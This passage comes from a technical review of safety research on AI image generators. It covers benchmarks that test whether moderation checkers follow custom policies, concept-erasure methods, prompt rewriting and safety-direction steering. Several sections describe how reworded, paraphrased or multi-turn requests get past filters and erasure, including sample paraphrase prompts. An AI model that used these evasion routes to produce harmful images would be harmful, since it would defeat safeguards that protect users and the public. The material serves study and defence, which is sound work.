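The three open models at the bottom show the opposite pattern, probably because they lack skill. Lee and colleagues also rated the severity of each result on a scale where 0 is a refusal, 1 is a harmless picture and 3 is a high risk. OmniGen2 averaged 1.29 on edits over several turns. Its average would have been at most about 0.5 if it had refused every request that did not end in an unsafe picture, so it must have drawn many harmless pictures, presumably because its edits drifted from the target over the four turns. If such a model improved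 at editing and nothing else changed, its unsafe rate would probably rise.

For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, every refusal of an image request came from the system around the model, although GPT-5 itself often refused requests for text. This reliance on external filters would help explain why the form of the input mattered, because a filter that checks each part of a request separately can miss a harm that arises only when the parts are combined. Both models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI's newer system checks the parts together.

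The results by category partly match OpenAI's. When Lee and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2, they found them relatively robust to requests for sexual and disturbing content but weaker on violence and on illicit or dangerous content. Both tests, which used different prompts and different judges, thus found that safeguards worked well for sexual content but poorly for wrongdoing. The tests differ on violence, because OpenAI's stack let through few violent pictures.

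### Rankings and changes over time

A generator that is safer on one benchmark can be less safe on another. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, from January 2026, compares Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, an existing benchmark for image generators. Nano Banana Pro's safe rate was 52% and Seedream's was 40%, and both did worst on violent and disturbing content. Seedream did better on FVH-Bench. The two generators refused at similarly low rates, but 86% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures scored above 4 for harm, compared with 59% of Seedream's.

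XSafeAI attributes the difference on T2ISafety to how the two products handle harmful requests. Nano Banana Pro changes the prompt to make the picture milder. Seedream mostly relies on filters, and when a request gets past them, it tends to produce highly toxic or disturbing images. Softening the prompt should therefore hold up better when users reword their requests, because it still offers some protection when a filter fails.

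It doesn't seem to have helped on FVH-Bench, where Nano Banana Pro averaged 4.84 for harm realisation. This may be because a generator can tone down a violent scene by leaving out the blood, whereas a forged certificate contains nothing that looks violent or sexual.

Drawing ability affects these rankings as well. Lee and colleagues also found that better generators tended to have higher unsafe rates, with a correlation of 0.53 across only four models. The stronger correlation in FVH-Bench comes from 11 models. In both studies the more capable models also differed in their safeguards and training, so neither study shows that capability by itself makes a product less safe.

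A product's behaviour can also change between tests. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated election disinformation tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, had run on image generators in the spring. They published the results on October 22, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections. Only one of the companies behind the six generators had made real safety improvements.

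OpenAI's figures for political content cover a similar period, from Images 2.0 in April to Images 2.5 in September. The share of prompts that ended in a violating picture fell from 1.06% to 0.35% with Sunburst. These percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, in which case the number of violating pictures would have fallen from three to one. OpenAI compared the two versions prompt by prompt, using a test that counts only the prompts whose outcome changed, and found no statistically significant difference in violating pictures shown for any category. When the unsafe rate is near 1%, reliably detecting that a new version has halved it could take several thousand prompts per category.

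## Do models judge by the policy text or by a fixed idea of what is unsafe?

Image generators are trained on examples rather than on the policy itself, so the policy's text affects what users can generate mostly through the safety checkers. If a checker follows some rules and overlooks others, users get good protection in some categories and little in the rest, however well the company wrote its policy.

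A checker can also appear to follow the policy without using it. Suppose the greeting-card company installs a checker that has learned a general idea of harm, such as nudity, gore and weapons. It will let every spider through, because spiders are not on the usual lists of harms. But at a company whose policy bans nudity, gore and weapons, the same checker would seem to follow the policy perfectly. To find out whether a checker uses the policy, a tester has to keep the picture fixed and change the policy so that the correct answer flips, which directly tests the second property of good alignment.

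Some developers already offer checkers for this purpose. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that can apply custom policies to text and images.

### One picture, five policies

The largest test of this kind for images is PolicyShiftBench, which Song, Xu and colleagues published in *PolicyShiftGuard* in July 2026. It has 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy combines one of seven categories, such as nudity or privacy, with a setting, such as a family website or a news archive. In each case, the model receives an image and seven policies, one per category, and must decide whether the image breaks any of them. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "block" in some cases and "allow" in others.

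The labels come from rules that a computer can execute. Three vision-language models first answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a licence plate, and the majority decided each answer. A short rule for each policy then turned these answers into a label.

Take a plate from an anatomy textbook that shows a naked adult. Two attributes are true of it, "exposed genitals" and "medical or educational", and the others are false. These are the relevant parts of two rules:

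- Family-safe policy: block if exposed genitals OR swimwear OR deep kissing OR …
- Medical-education policy: block if (exposed genitals AND NOT medical or educational) OR deep kissing OR …

The family-safe rule blocks the plate because its first condition is true. The medical rule allows it, because the second attribute cancels the first. PolicyShiftBench has three more policies on nudity, and their rules give these results:

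| Policy | Exposed genitals | Verdict on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Family website | Never allowed | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Never allowed | Block |
| General social media | Allowed in art, cultural customs and sport | Block |
| Creative community | Allowed in art and medicine | Allow |
| Medical education | Allowed in medicine | Allow |

To measure whether a model follows such changes, Song and colleagues defined the Policy Shift Score. They group the cases that share an image x and a category c, and list every pair of cases in the group whose correct answers differ. A pair counts only if the model gets both cases right:

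s(x, c) = pairs with both answers right / all pairs whose correct answers differ

The Policy Shift Score is the average of s over all groups that contain at least one such pair.

The benchmark has two halves with different policies, and the medical policy is in the second half. With the other four policies, the plate gives one "allow" and three "blocks", which makes three pairs. A model that always blocks gets three of the four cases right but none of the pairs. A model whose only mistake is allowing the plate on social media also gets three cases right, but it gets two of the three pairs, so its score for this group is 67%.

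### Why ordinary scores mislead

Many tests of checkers report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really break the policy) and recall (the share of violating images that the checker flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In PolicyShiftBench, the correct answer is "block" in exactly half of the cases. A model that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67%, but its Policy Shift Score is 0. Random guessing with a 50% chance of "block" gives an F1 of about 50% and a Policy Shift Score of about 25%, since it gets both sides of a pair right a quarter of the time.

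The table compares some of the tested models with these two simple strategies. Llama Guard 4 and QwenGuard are specialised safety checkers, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a small general model.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
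| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2% | 39.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | – |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its accuracy and F1 in the first half of the benchmark imply that it flagged about 97% of the cases there. Llama Guard 4 flagged too few, only about one case in nine.

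A low Policy Shift Score doesn't prove that a model has a fixed idea of harm, because a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything also scores close to 0. QwenGuard-7B provides better evidence of a fixed idea. Its scores imply that it flagged about 37% of cases. If it had flagged cases at random at that rate, it would have got 0.37 × 0.63, or about 23%, of the pairs right. It got only 9.6% right, so it must often have given the same verdict on the same image whatever the policy.

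GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly respond to the policy, but they still failed about half of the pairs. Song and colleagues give no Policy Shift Score for people. If people's mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 89% would mean passing about 79% of pairs.

### What size and reasoning add

Larger models did better. The Policy Shift Score of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 2.4% with 3 billion parameters to 4.8% with 7 billion, 9.4% with 32 billion and 27.4% with 72 billion. Even the largest version scored barely higher than random guessing. Size is probably not the main thing limiting performance, because PolicyShiftGuard, a 7-billion-parameter checker that Song and colleagues trained for the task, outperformed every model in the table.

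Reasoning before answering also helped, but it was slow. It raised Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4% to 17.8% and increased the time per decision from 0.09 to 20 seconds. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 18.6% to 29.8%, while its time per decision rose from 0.12 to 13 seconds. Such delays would be noticeable in a service that checks every picture before showing it. Reasoning also lowered the smaller model's F1 from 47.4% to 31.6%, so it would seem harmful if judged by F1 alone.

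Song and colleagues also conclude that many models find nudity and violence easier than brands, privacy or text in images. Their accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the share of violations differs between categories. In the first half of the benchmark, Qwen3.5-0.8B flagged almost nothing and was right in 100% of the brand cases and 17% of the nudity cases. Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged almost everything and was right in 0% of the brand cases and 82% of the nudity cases. We can learn little from these scores about how well either model understood the rules.

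### Nearly identical pictures

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) varied the picture as well as the policy. To build its benchmark, SafeEditBench, the researchers took harmful images from an existing test set and had Google's image editor Nano Banana change only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled both versions under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. No image breaks L1, and 59% break L5. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 128 images in one passage and 62 pairs in another, but the published scores for L1 fit a total of 118 images, or 59 pairs.

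L1 is the simplest test, since the right answer is always "safe". Qwen2.5-VL-7B still flagged 53% of the images, QwenGuard-7B flagged 84%, and another general model, GLM-4V-9B, flagged all of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 53% amounts to 62 images, and the checker LlavaGuard-7B flagged 60. Both counts are close to 59, the number of harmful originals, so these two models may have picked out the images that most policies would ban, though the paper doesn't list which ones they flagged. Llama Guard passed every image under L1, but it also caught no violations under L2, L3 or L5.

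Piao and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate labelled answers, using one policy per copy, and tested each copy on all five policies. In this table, the L1 column shows accuracy and the other columns show F1.

| Trained on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L4 | 63% | 15% | 41% | 74% | 58% |
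| L5 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 73% | 84% |

The copy trained on L1 learned to answer "safe" every time. Every training label was "safe", so it could get perfect results without using the policy. The copy trained on L4 got worse at the stricter L5. Training on L5 mostly helped with L5. It lowered scores by only 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2, though Piao and colleagues call these drops severe. When they used reinforcement learning instead, as in their own checker SafeGuard-VL, every score stayed within about 5 points of the untrained model's.

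F1 is also a poor way to compare the five policies, because it depends on how many images break each one. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74% under L5, which is higher than the untrained model's 70%. The model trained on L5 scores 84%, the only score in that column clearly above 74%.

The sharpest contrast is between QwenGuard-7B, a specialised model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general one. On a benchmark that uses the policy QwenGuard was trained for, it scored 84.6% and the general model scored 57.1%. On SafeEditBench, QwenGuard scored 32.8% and the general model scored 48.7%. QwenGuard had also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When the researchers showed it a street scene and asked a multiple-choice question about the number of oncoming cars, to be answered with a single letter, it replied with a safety verdict on the picture.

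### Are the tests measuring obedience to odd rules?

Some of these policies are strange. Google's Gemini model wrote the five for SafeEditBench, and L5 reads like the law of a fictional theocracy, banning pictures of a kiss and treating a ballot box as a symbol of rebellion. Piao and colleagues describe L4 as close to mainstream norms, but it forbids images that question the legitimacy of the state. A model that fails to enforce such rules may still enforce ordinary ones well, and some people would prefer a model that resisted the strange ones. *SafePyramid* (2026) makes a related distinction for text between following any instruction, such as "Never use emojis", and applying safety rules.

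Piao and colleagues included the counterintuitive policies to test whether models follow the text, and they attribute the failures to a mismatch between the models' built-in sense of safety and the rules. Under a policy that matches common sense, a model that ignores the rules gives the same answers as one that reads them, so only a policy that departs from common sense can distinguish the two. However, the scores give little information about how often a checker would go wrong under an ordinary policy.

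PolicyShiftBench mostly uses plausible settings, but it has one very odd rule. A policy for a bank's identity checks blocks every image *except* those that show an identity document or a bank card. This rule accounts for the 150 privacy cases in the second half of the benchmark. Song and colleagues compared 19 models with their own, and 14 of the 19 were right in fewer than half of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 17%, and only Gemini 3 Flash, at 92%, followed the rule reliably.

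Odd rules explain some of the failures but not most of them. Without these 150 cases, Claude's accuracy in the second half would rise from 53.5% to about 60%, and GPT-5.4's from 68.9% to 72%. People reached 90% with the odd rule included. In the first half, which doesn't contain that rule, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored only 43% and 45% on the Policy Shift Score.

### Rules from real platforms

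*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its rules from the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, rather than inventing policies, and recorded how the rules interact. In one task, a model was given an image with a text, an audience (general or children) and a purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). The researchers changed the audience and purpose but kept the image and text the same. A model passed a case only if it answered correctly for every version.

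The best model tested passed 35.4% of the cases, while human experts passed 84.2%. This result is the most relevant to reframing, since a stated purpose is what many users add to a request, and strange rules can't explain it.

The more detailed scores suggest that LLaVAGuard-7B, a specialised checker, had learned to spot forbidden content without learning how exceptions work. It was the best of all the tested models at recognising whether an image contained what a rule describes, with an F1 of 83.7%, but its F1 on conditions about purpose was 35.9%. It scored 0% when asked which rules override others, as an exception for awareness campaigns overrides a ban, while a general model of the same size scored 38.2%.

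In another task, models had to decide whether they had enough information to apply a policy. Lu and colleagues gave them a list of the individual rules and the relations between them, but this did not solve the problem, and scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

A text-only experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a checker built to apply policies that users write, did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7 points.

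General models look better in a test on real posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models the network's policy in increasing detail. With only short definitions of each category, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flags and raised F1 by up to 25% on a random sample of posts, so the models did use the text. However, only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy, so a few posts can change the F1 score a lot. The extra rules also made an ordinary idea of harm more precise, which is easier than reversing it.

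Llama Guard again did worse than a general model, with an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts compared with 0.44 for the model it was built from. It still did worse when given the full policy. In tests by several separate teams, specialised checkers did worse than general models on both images and text. Training on one fixed policy probably makes a checker better at recognising violations of that policy but worse at applying new rules. This explanation fits DynaGuard less well, because its developers trained it to accept different policies.

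### Errors in the labels

Some of the failures may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark. Song and colleagues had people review PolicyShiftBench's labels, and the reviewers judged 95% of them reasonable. If the other 5% are wrong and the errors are independent, a model that made no mistakes would match both labels in about 90% of pairs, well above Gemini 3 Flash's 50.6%.

The anatomy plate shows how a doubtful label can arise. The social media policy forbids exposed genitals outside art, cultural customs and sport, but it also allows medical and educational content, so a careful reader could decide either way. The executable rule has no medical exception, so the label is "block", and a model that allows the plate is scored as wrong. The three models that supplied the attributes may also have shared some mistakes. They agreed on 97.5% of the answers, but with 53 questions per image, they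 still disagreed more than once per image on average.

### From judging pictures to drawing them

These tests all examined models that judge content, and none tested a generator under two different policies. The results therefore apply most directly to the check on finished pictures. They also matter for published unsafe rates, because similar models do much of the grading. A grader that applies a fixed standard of harm will miscount whenever a company's policy differs from that standard.

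How far these results apply to reframed requests depends on where the context comes from. The medical exception in PolicyShiftBench depends on an attribute of the image, and an anatomy plate usually looks medical. A checker in an image generator may have only the user's statement that a picture is for a biology lesson, when the picture would look the same without that purpose. Song and colleagues also tested only English policies and single images, so their results don't cover conversations in which a user changes a picture over several turns.

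A mistake by the checker doesn't always affect the user, because the generator may have drawn something harmless. To measure the effect on users, a tester would send the same requests through a complete safety stack under two versions of the policy and compare the resulting pictures. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Gemini because only the companies can change the policy.

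## What makes a generator's safety training hold under new wording?

Concept erasure misses many synonyms and even more descriptions, because it mostly changes how the generator responds to a name. A more durable protection would act on something that all wordings of a request share. Researchers have looked for this in a longer list of expressions, the embedding of the whole prompt, the finished picture, and the inside of a language model. Only the approach with the longer list retrains the generator, so a company could switch off the other three for an account that qualifies for an exception.

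### Erasing a set of expressions

*CRCE*, which extends ESD, starts from the observation that a concept's prompt embedding can be closer to those of other concepts than to that of its own subtype. In the embedding space of CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.42) and "pig" (0.47) than to "guide dog" (0.54). A method that erased everything within a fixed distance of "dog" therefore couldn't remove guide dogs without also removing cats and pigs.

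CRCE therefore asks a language model for two lists. The first contains 15 expressions that should disappear together with the concept, including synonyms, subtypes and descriptions. For Mickey Mouse, one could be "The first mouse character by Walt Disney". The second contains 15 neighbours that should stay, such as "cat" and "pig" for "dog". The language model also rates its certainty about each entry, which becomes a weight w between 0.2 and 1. Training then minimises

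loss = loss_ESD + (1/M) Σ w·‖ε(z, t, c′) − target‖² + (1/N) Σ w·‖ε(z, t, r) − ε\*(z, t, r)‖²

The first sum pulls each expression c′ towards the target ESD uses for the concept's name. The second keeps the noise estimate for each neighbour r where the original model had it. Each training step draws M = 5 expressions and N = 3 neighbours at random.

The researchers used ten expressions per concept for training and kept five for testing. A vision-language model then judged whether each picture showed the concept. For 20 kinds of object, it said yes this often:

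| Prompt | Unmodified model | ESD | MACE | CRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 83.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Expressions that CRCE trained on | 87.2% | 37.7% | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| Expressions kept for testing | 91.6% | 39.9% | 9.1% | 26.3% |
| Neighbours kept for testing (higher is better) | 80.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 79.6% |

Compared with ESD, CRCE cut the surviving share from 43% to 15% for expressions it had trained on and from 44% to 29% for new ones, so about half of the improvement carried over. MACE removed more of the new expressions than CRCE but damaged more neighbouring concepts. For cartoon and film characters, CRCE was hardly better than ESD on new expressions (7.5% against 7.7%). The researchers left explicit content to future work.

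A longer list may matter less than which concept the generator draws in place of the erased one. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied this replacement for ten concepts while keeping the erasure method fixed. As in Bui and colleagues' tests, replacements that overlapped with the concept erased too little, and closely related ones worked best. Unrelated ones did the most damage to other concepts. Siblings, which belong to the same broader category as the concept but exclude it, gave the best balance between erasing the concept and preserving others. For example, a beetle is a sibling of a spider, but a tarantula is not, because every tarantula is a spider.

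SELECT chooses the replacement in four steps:

1. A language model lists siblings of the concept.
2. A second language model measures how strongly each sibling brings to mind the words that people associate with the concept. SELECT drops the siblings with the highest scores.
3. SELECT puts each remaining sibling into ordinary prompts in place of the concept and measures how natural the sentences are. The most natural sibling becomes the replacement.
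4. The next-best siblings become the list of neighbours to protect.

For the greeting-card company, the associated words might be "web" and "legs". If their average probability is 0.10 after "spider", 0.06 after "scorpion" and 0.02 after "beetle", the scorpion scores 0.6 and the beetle 0.2 relative to the spider, so SELECT ranks the beetle higher. The second step addresses a problem Zhang and colleagues found with "blood". After erasure, a prompt with words such as "wound" and "stain" could still produce red stains.

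One experiment used SELECT with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, to erase nine objects. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the object in 94.6% of pictures generated from synonyms and variants. Erasure with a generic replacement such as "sky" lowered this to 44.1%. Erasure with SELECT lowered it to 7.6%, with 0% for bananas and 22% for garbage trucks. Recognition of neighbouring concepts stayed at about 92% in both cases. SPEED received only the object's name to erase, so the gain on synonyms came from the replacement and the protected neighbours.

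These methods may be harder to apply to a policy category. Zhang and colleagues found that erasing a broad concept such as "dog" depended on changes across more of the generator's layers than erasing "corgi", and was more sensitive to the choice of replacement. "Harassment" is much broader than "dog". It also has no obvious sibling concept to serve as the replacement, since a picture of friends joking can contain the same people and objects as a picture of harassment.

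### Removing the concept from the whole prompt

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, subtract the concept from the prompt embedding before the image network receives it. Some earlier methods edit the embeddings of individual words. But a text encoder mixes information between words, so traces of "spider" also end up in the embedding of "pillow". Semantic Surgery changes the entire sequence:

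1. It computes a direction for the concept, Δ = E("spider") − E(""), where E("") is the embedding of an empty prompt.
2. It measures the cosine α between the user's prompt embedding e and Δ, and turns it into a presence score: ρ = σ((α − β) / 0.02). Here σ is the same function as in DPO, and β is a threshold that the researchers set for each task.
3. If ρ is at least 0.5, it replaces e with e′ = e − ρΔ. Otherwise it leaves the prompt alone.

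With invented cosines and β = 0.20, four requests to the greeting-card company might turn out like this:

| Request | α | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A hairy spider on a pillow" | 0.26 | 0.95 | Subtract 95% of Δ |
| "A furry eight-legged web-builder, resting on a pillow" | 0.23 | 0.82 | Subtract 82% of Δ |
| "The lodger in the barn who catches flies in her net" | 0.19 | 0.38 | No change |
| "A red pillow" | 0.12 | 0.02 | No change |

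The paraphrase only has to point far enough in the spider's direction, whether or not it is on any list. The third request doesn't point far enough that way.

An erased object can also return because the image network associates it with something else in the prompt, as it might associate barns with spiders. Semantic Surgery therefore has an optional second pass. If a detector finds the concept in the image, the method subtracts the concept from the original embedding and generates a new image.

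Xiong and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrased prompts, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". The table shows how often an object detector found the erased object, and how often it found the other nine objects when a prompt asked for them. Receler is an erasure method from 2024.

| Method | Erased object, plain prompt | Erased object, paraphrase | Other objects |
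|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| ESD-x | 22.2% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 85.5% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.1% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.6% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.6% |

The published percentages are consistent with 50 pictures per object generated from paraphrased prompts. If so, the 2.0% represents 10 pictures out of 500, compared with 50 for Receler and 69 for MACE.

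This comparison favours Semantic Surgery, because its second pass was on and the other methods had no detector to correct them. But the subtraction alone probably accounts for much of its advantage. With the second pass off, Semantic Surgery had an unsafe rate of 1.05% on 380 prompts designed to get past concept erasure, compared with 3.95% for MACE.

The method also works well when many concepts are erased. When a prompt contains several of them, it subtracts the embedding of a joint phrase such as "gull, sparrow", because subtracting the two birds separately would twice remove what all birds have in common. After Xiong and colleagues erased 100 celebrities this way, a face classifier recognised about 0.5% of them and still recognised 94% of the celebrities they wanted to keep.

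The method suits airplanes and celebrities because each has a name that gives a clear direction and a detector that can recognise it. It also works for nudity. With the words "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" and the second pass, it cut the number of exposed body parts in I2P pictures from 751 to 1. It is less clear which words would give a direction for fraud, because a forged bank letter and a real one could have nearly the same description.

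### Checking the picture and rewriting the request

A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on the user's wording. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model that takes the original request and the latest picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. The generator makes another picture from the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

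To create training data for the editor, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a picture from each of 3,390 I2P prompts. GPT-4.1 then decided whether to keep each picture or rewrite its prompt, and the editor, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, learned to imitate these decisions. The editor was then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward rose when Q16 rated the new picture safer than the old one and when the new picture matched the original request better. The editor also received a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture, so rewriting was the better choice only if it was likely to raise the rest of the reward by more than 0.3.

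The test used 50 I2P prompts from each of six categories. A picture counted as inappropriate if Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it. POSI, an earlier method, rewrites the prompt once without seeing a picture. BLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scored how well each picture matched the original request.

| Method | Inappropriate pictures | Match to the request |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | – |
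| POSI | 24% | 0.230 |
| At most one round | 18% | 0.233 |
| At most two rounds | 15% | 0.219 |
| At most three rounds | 13% | 0.212 |

Most of the benefit came in the first round. Later rounds made the pictures slightly safer but moved them further from what the user had asked for. Safety improved in every category, including harassment, which fell from 43% to 10%. SafeDiffusion-R1 without its safe phrases had not reduced harassment.

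However, Q16 helped set the reward and grade the results, so the editor may partly have learned to score well on Q16. The editor also changed far too much, keeping just 8% of the original pictures when only about half were inappropriate. A larger editor with 7 billion parameters kept 37%. After three rounds, its pictures matched the requests better (0.239) and were only a little less safe (16%).

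I2P's prompts are more realistic than ChatGPT's paraphrases, but each appears in only one wording, so the test can't show whether rephrasing a request would change the outcome.

Every round also requires generating another picture. A generator that reasons before it draws can avoid some of these extra pictures. OpenAI's thinking mode, for example, produced far fewer violating pictures than standard mode, but the published rates don't show whether reasoning helps more with reworded requests than with plain ones.

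### Borrowing a safety direction from a language model

Language models learn from far more text than most image generators do, so their representations of harm may depend less on particular words. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer this knowledge of harm to a generator without showing it any harmful examples.

The safety direction v is calculated from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse lying there. A language model such as Llama 3.1 processes each prompt, and the numbers in its last layer are averaged over all the words. v is the average difference between the results for the safe and unsafe versions.

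An image generator can't use the safety direction from the language model directly, because its text encoder represents text with different numbers. Poppi and colleagues therefore ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and looked for a mapping from the language model's results to the text encoder's. For example, if two harmless captions sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the language model and at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in the text encoder, the mapping is a counterclockwise quarter turn that doubles length. It turns a safety direction of (0.6, 0.8) into (−1.6, 1.2).

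During generation, the method adds the translated direction v′ to the embedding h of every word in the prompt:

h′ = h + αv′

The unmodified generator has a strength α of 0. The results below are the share of pictures from the full I2P set that Q16 or a nudity detector flagged, with Llama 3.1 as the source and α set to 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others. The flexible mapping can stretch the space as well as turn it, which the rotation cannot do.

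| Generator | Unmodified | Random direction | Generator's own direction | Transferred by rotation | Transferred by flexible mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% |

The fifth column looks best, but a low rate of flagged pictures isn't enough on its own. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, pushing the prompt in a random direction also removed over 40% of the flagged pictures, presumably because the pictures no longer showed what the prompt described. Z-Image-Turbo's 0.2% rate came with severe damage to its pictures, whose distance from a set of safe reference pictures rose from 31.7 to 73.5. The Flux models are stronger evidence because a random direction barely helped there. On Flux1-Schnell,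 the rotation cut the rate to an eighth and raised the distance only from 29.2 to 34.4.

This method adds the same correction to every prompt, so it doesn't need to detect forbidden requests. Unlike with Semantic Surgery, new wording can't get a request past a threshold. But the method also applies the correction to harmless requests, such as one for a birthday cake. Poppi and colleagues didn't reword requests in their tests, so we don't yet know whether the direction works equally well for different wordings of the same request.

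The paraphrase tests in CRCE, SELECT and Semantic Surgery covered objects, characters and celebrities, and language models wrote many of the paraphrases. A test that addressed both limits would have people rephrase requests about harassment or fraud in their own words, then compare the outcomes across the wordings of each request.

### Combining protections

A developer might hope to add these protections together. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this can fail. They started with DUO, a preference optimisation method, and trained versions of four different strengths. To each they added either the keyword steering from *Safe Latent Diffusion* or SAFREE, which moves the prompt's word embeddings away from a list of harmful phrases. These were the unsafe rates on 95 prompts about nudity and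 150 about violence:

| Strength of DUO | Nudity: DUO alone | With steering | With SAFREE | Violence: DUO alone | With steering | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 39.3% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Strong | 7.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| Weak | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| Weakest | 55.8% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 81.3% | 42.0% | 42.7% |

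The paper's title is too sweeping. The second protection lowered the unsafe rate in 11 of the 16 combinations, and it nearly halved the rate for violence when DUO was weakest. In four combinations, though, the unsafe rate was higher than with DUO alone. The largest increase for nudity, from 7.4% to 15.8%, was a difference of eight pictures.

Shin and colleagues attribute the failures to both protections relying on the same words. Keyword steering works only if the generator responds to a word such as "nudity". If the generator has learned to ignore that word, steering against it has no effect, even though other inputs can still produce nudity. Steering could even backfire after ESD, which makes the word "spider" push pictures away from spiders. Steering against the word would then push them back towards spiders.

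To fix this, Shin and colleagues used harmful pictures to compute an embedding that still made the trained model produce such content, then steered the model away from that embedding instead of the words. With weak DUO training, the unsafe rate for nudity fell from 28.4% to 1.1%, though the pictures also changed more.

Jeon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On I2P, 24% of pictures were inappropriate with ESD alone, and adding POSI, which only rewrites text, did not change that rate. Adding their own editor, which takes the picture as input, cut it to 12%. Protections seem to combine better when they check different things.

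### Protection after harmless fine-tuning

Users and companies often train an open generator further, for instance on a new art style. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether protection survives this when the new data contain nothing harmful. The team applied 11 safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each resulting model on about 5,000 ordinary photographs with captions. Some models that had been safe produced explicit or violent pictures again. Picture quality improved for all 11, so a developer who checked only quality would have considered the update a success.

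SPQR gives each method a robustness score based on the change in harmfulness Δh:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

By this formula, a score of 0.5 means no change, and lower scores mean the model became more harmful. But the published scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. The SalUn method started with a safety score of 99.8%, so its harmfulness could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which would give a robustness of at most 0.55. Its published score is 0.73. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how much protection each one lost, and Alam and colleagues also recommend reading them as a ranking.

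The methods RECE (0.98) and UCE (0.94) scored highest after further training on ordinary photographs, ahead of ESD (0.68) and MACE (0.66), while two others scored below 0.2. The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. ESD scored 0.95 when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, but averaged 0.29 after full fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi.

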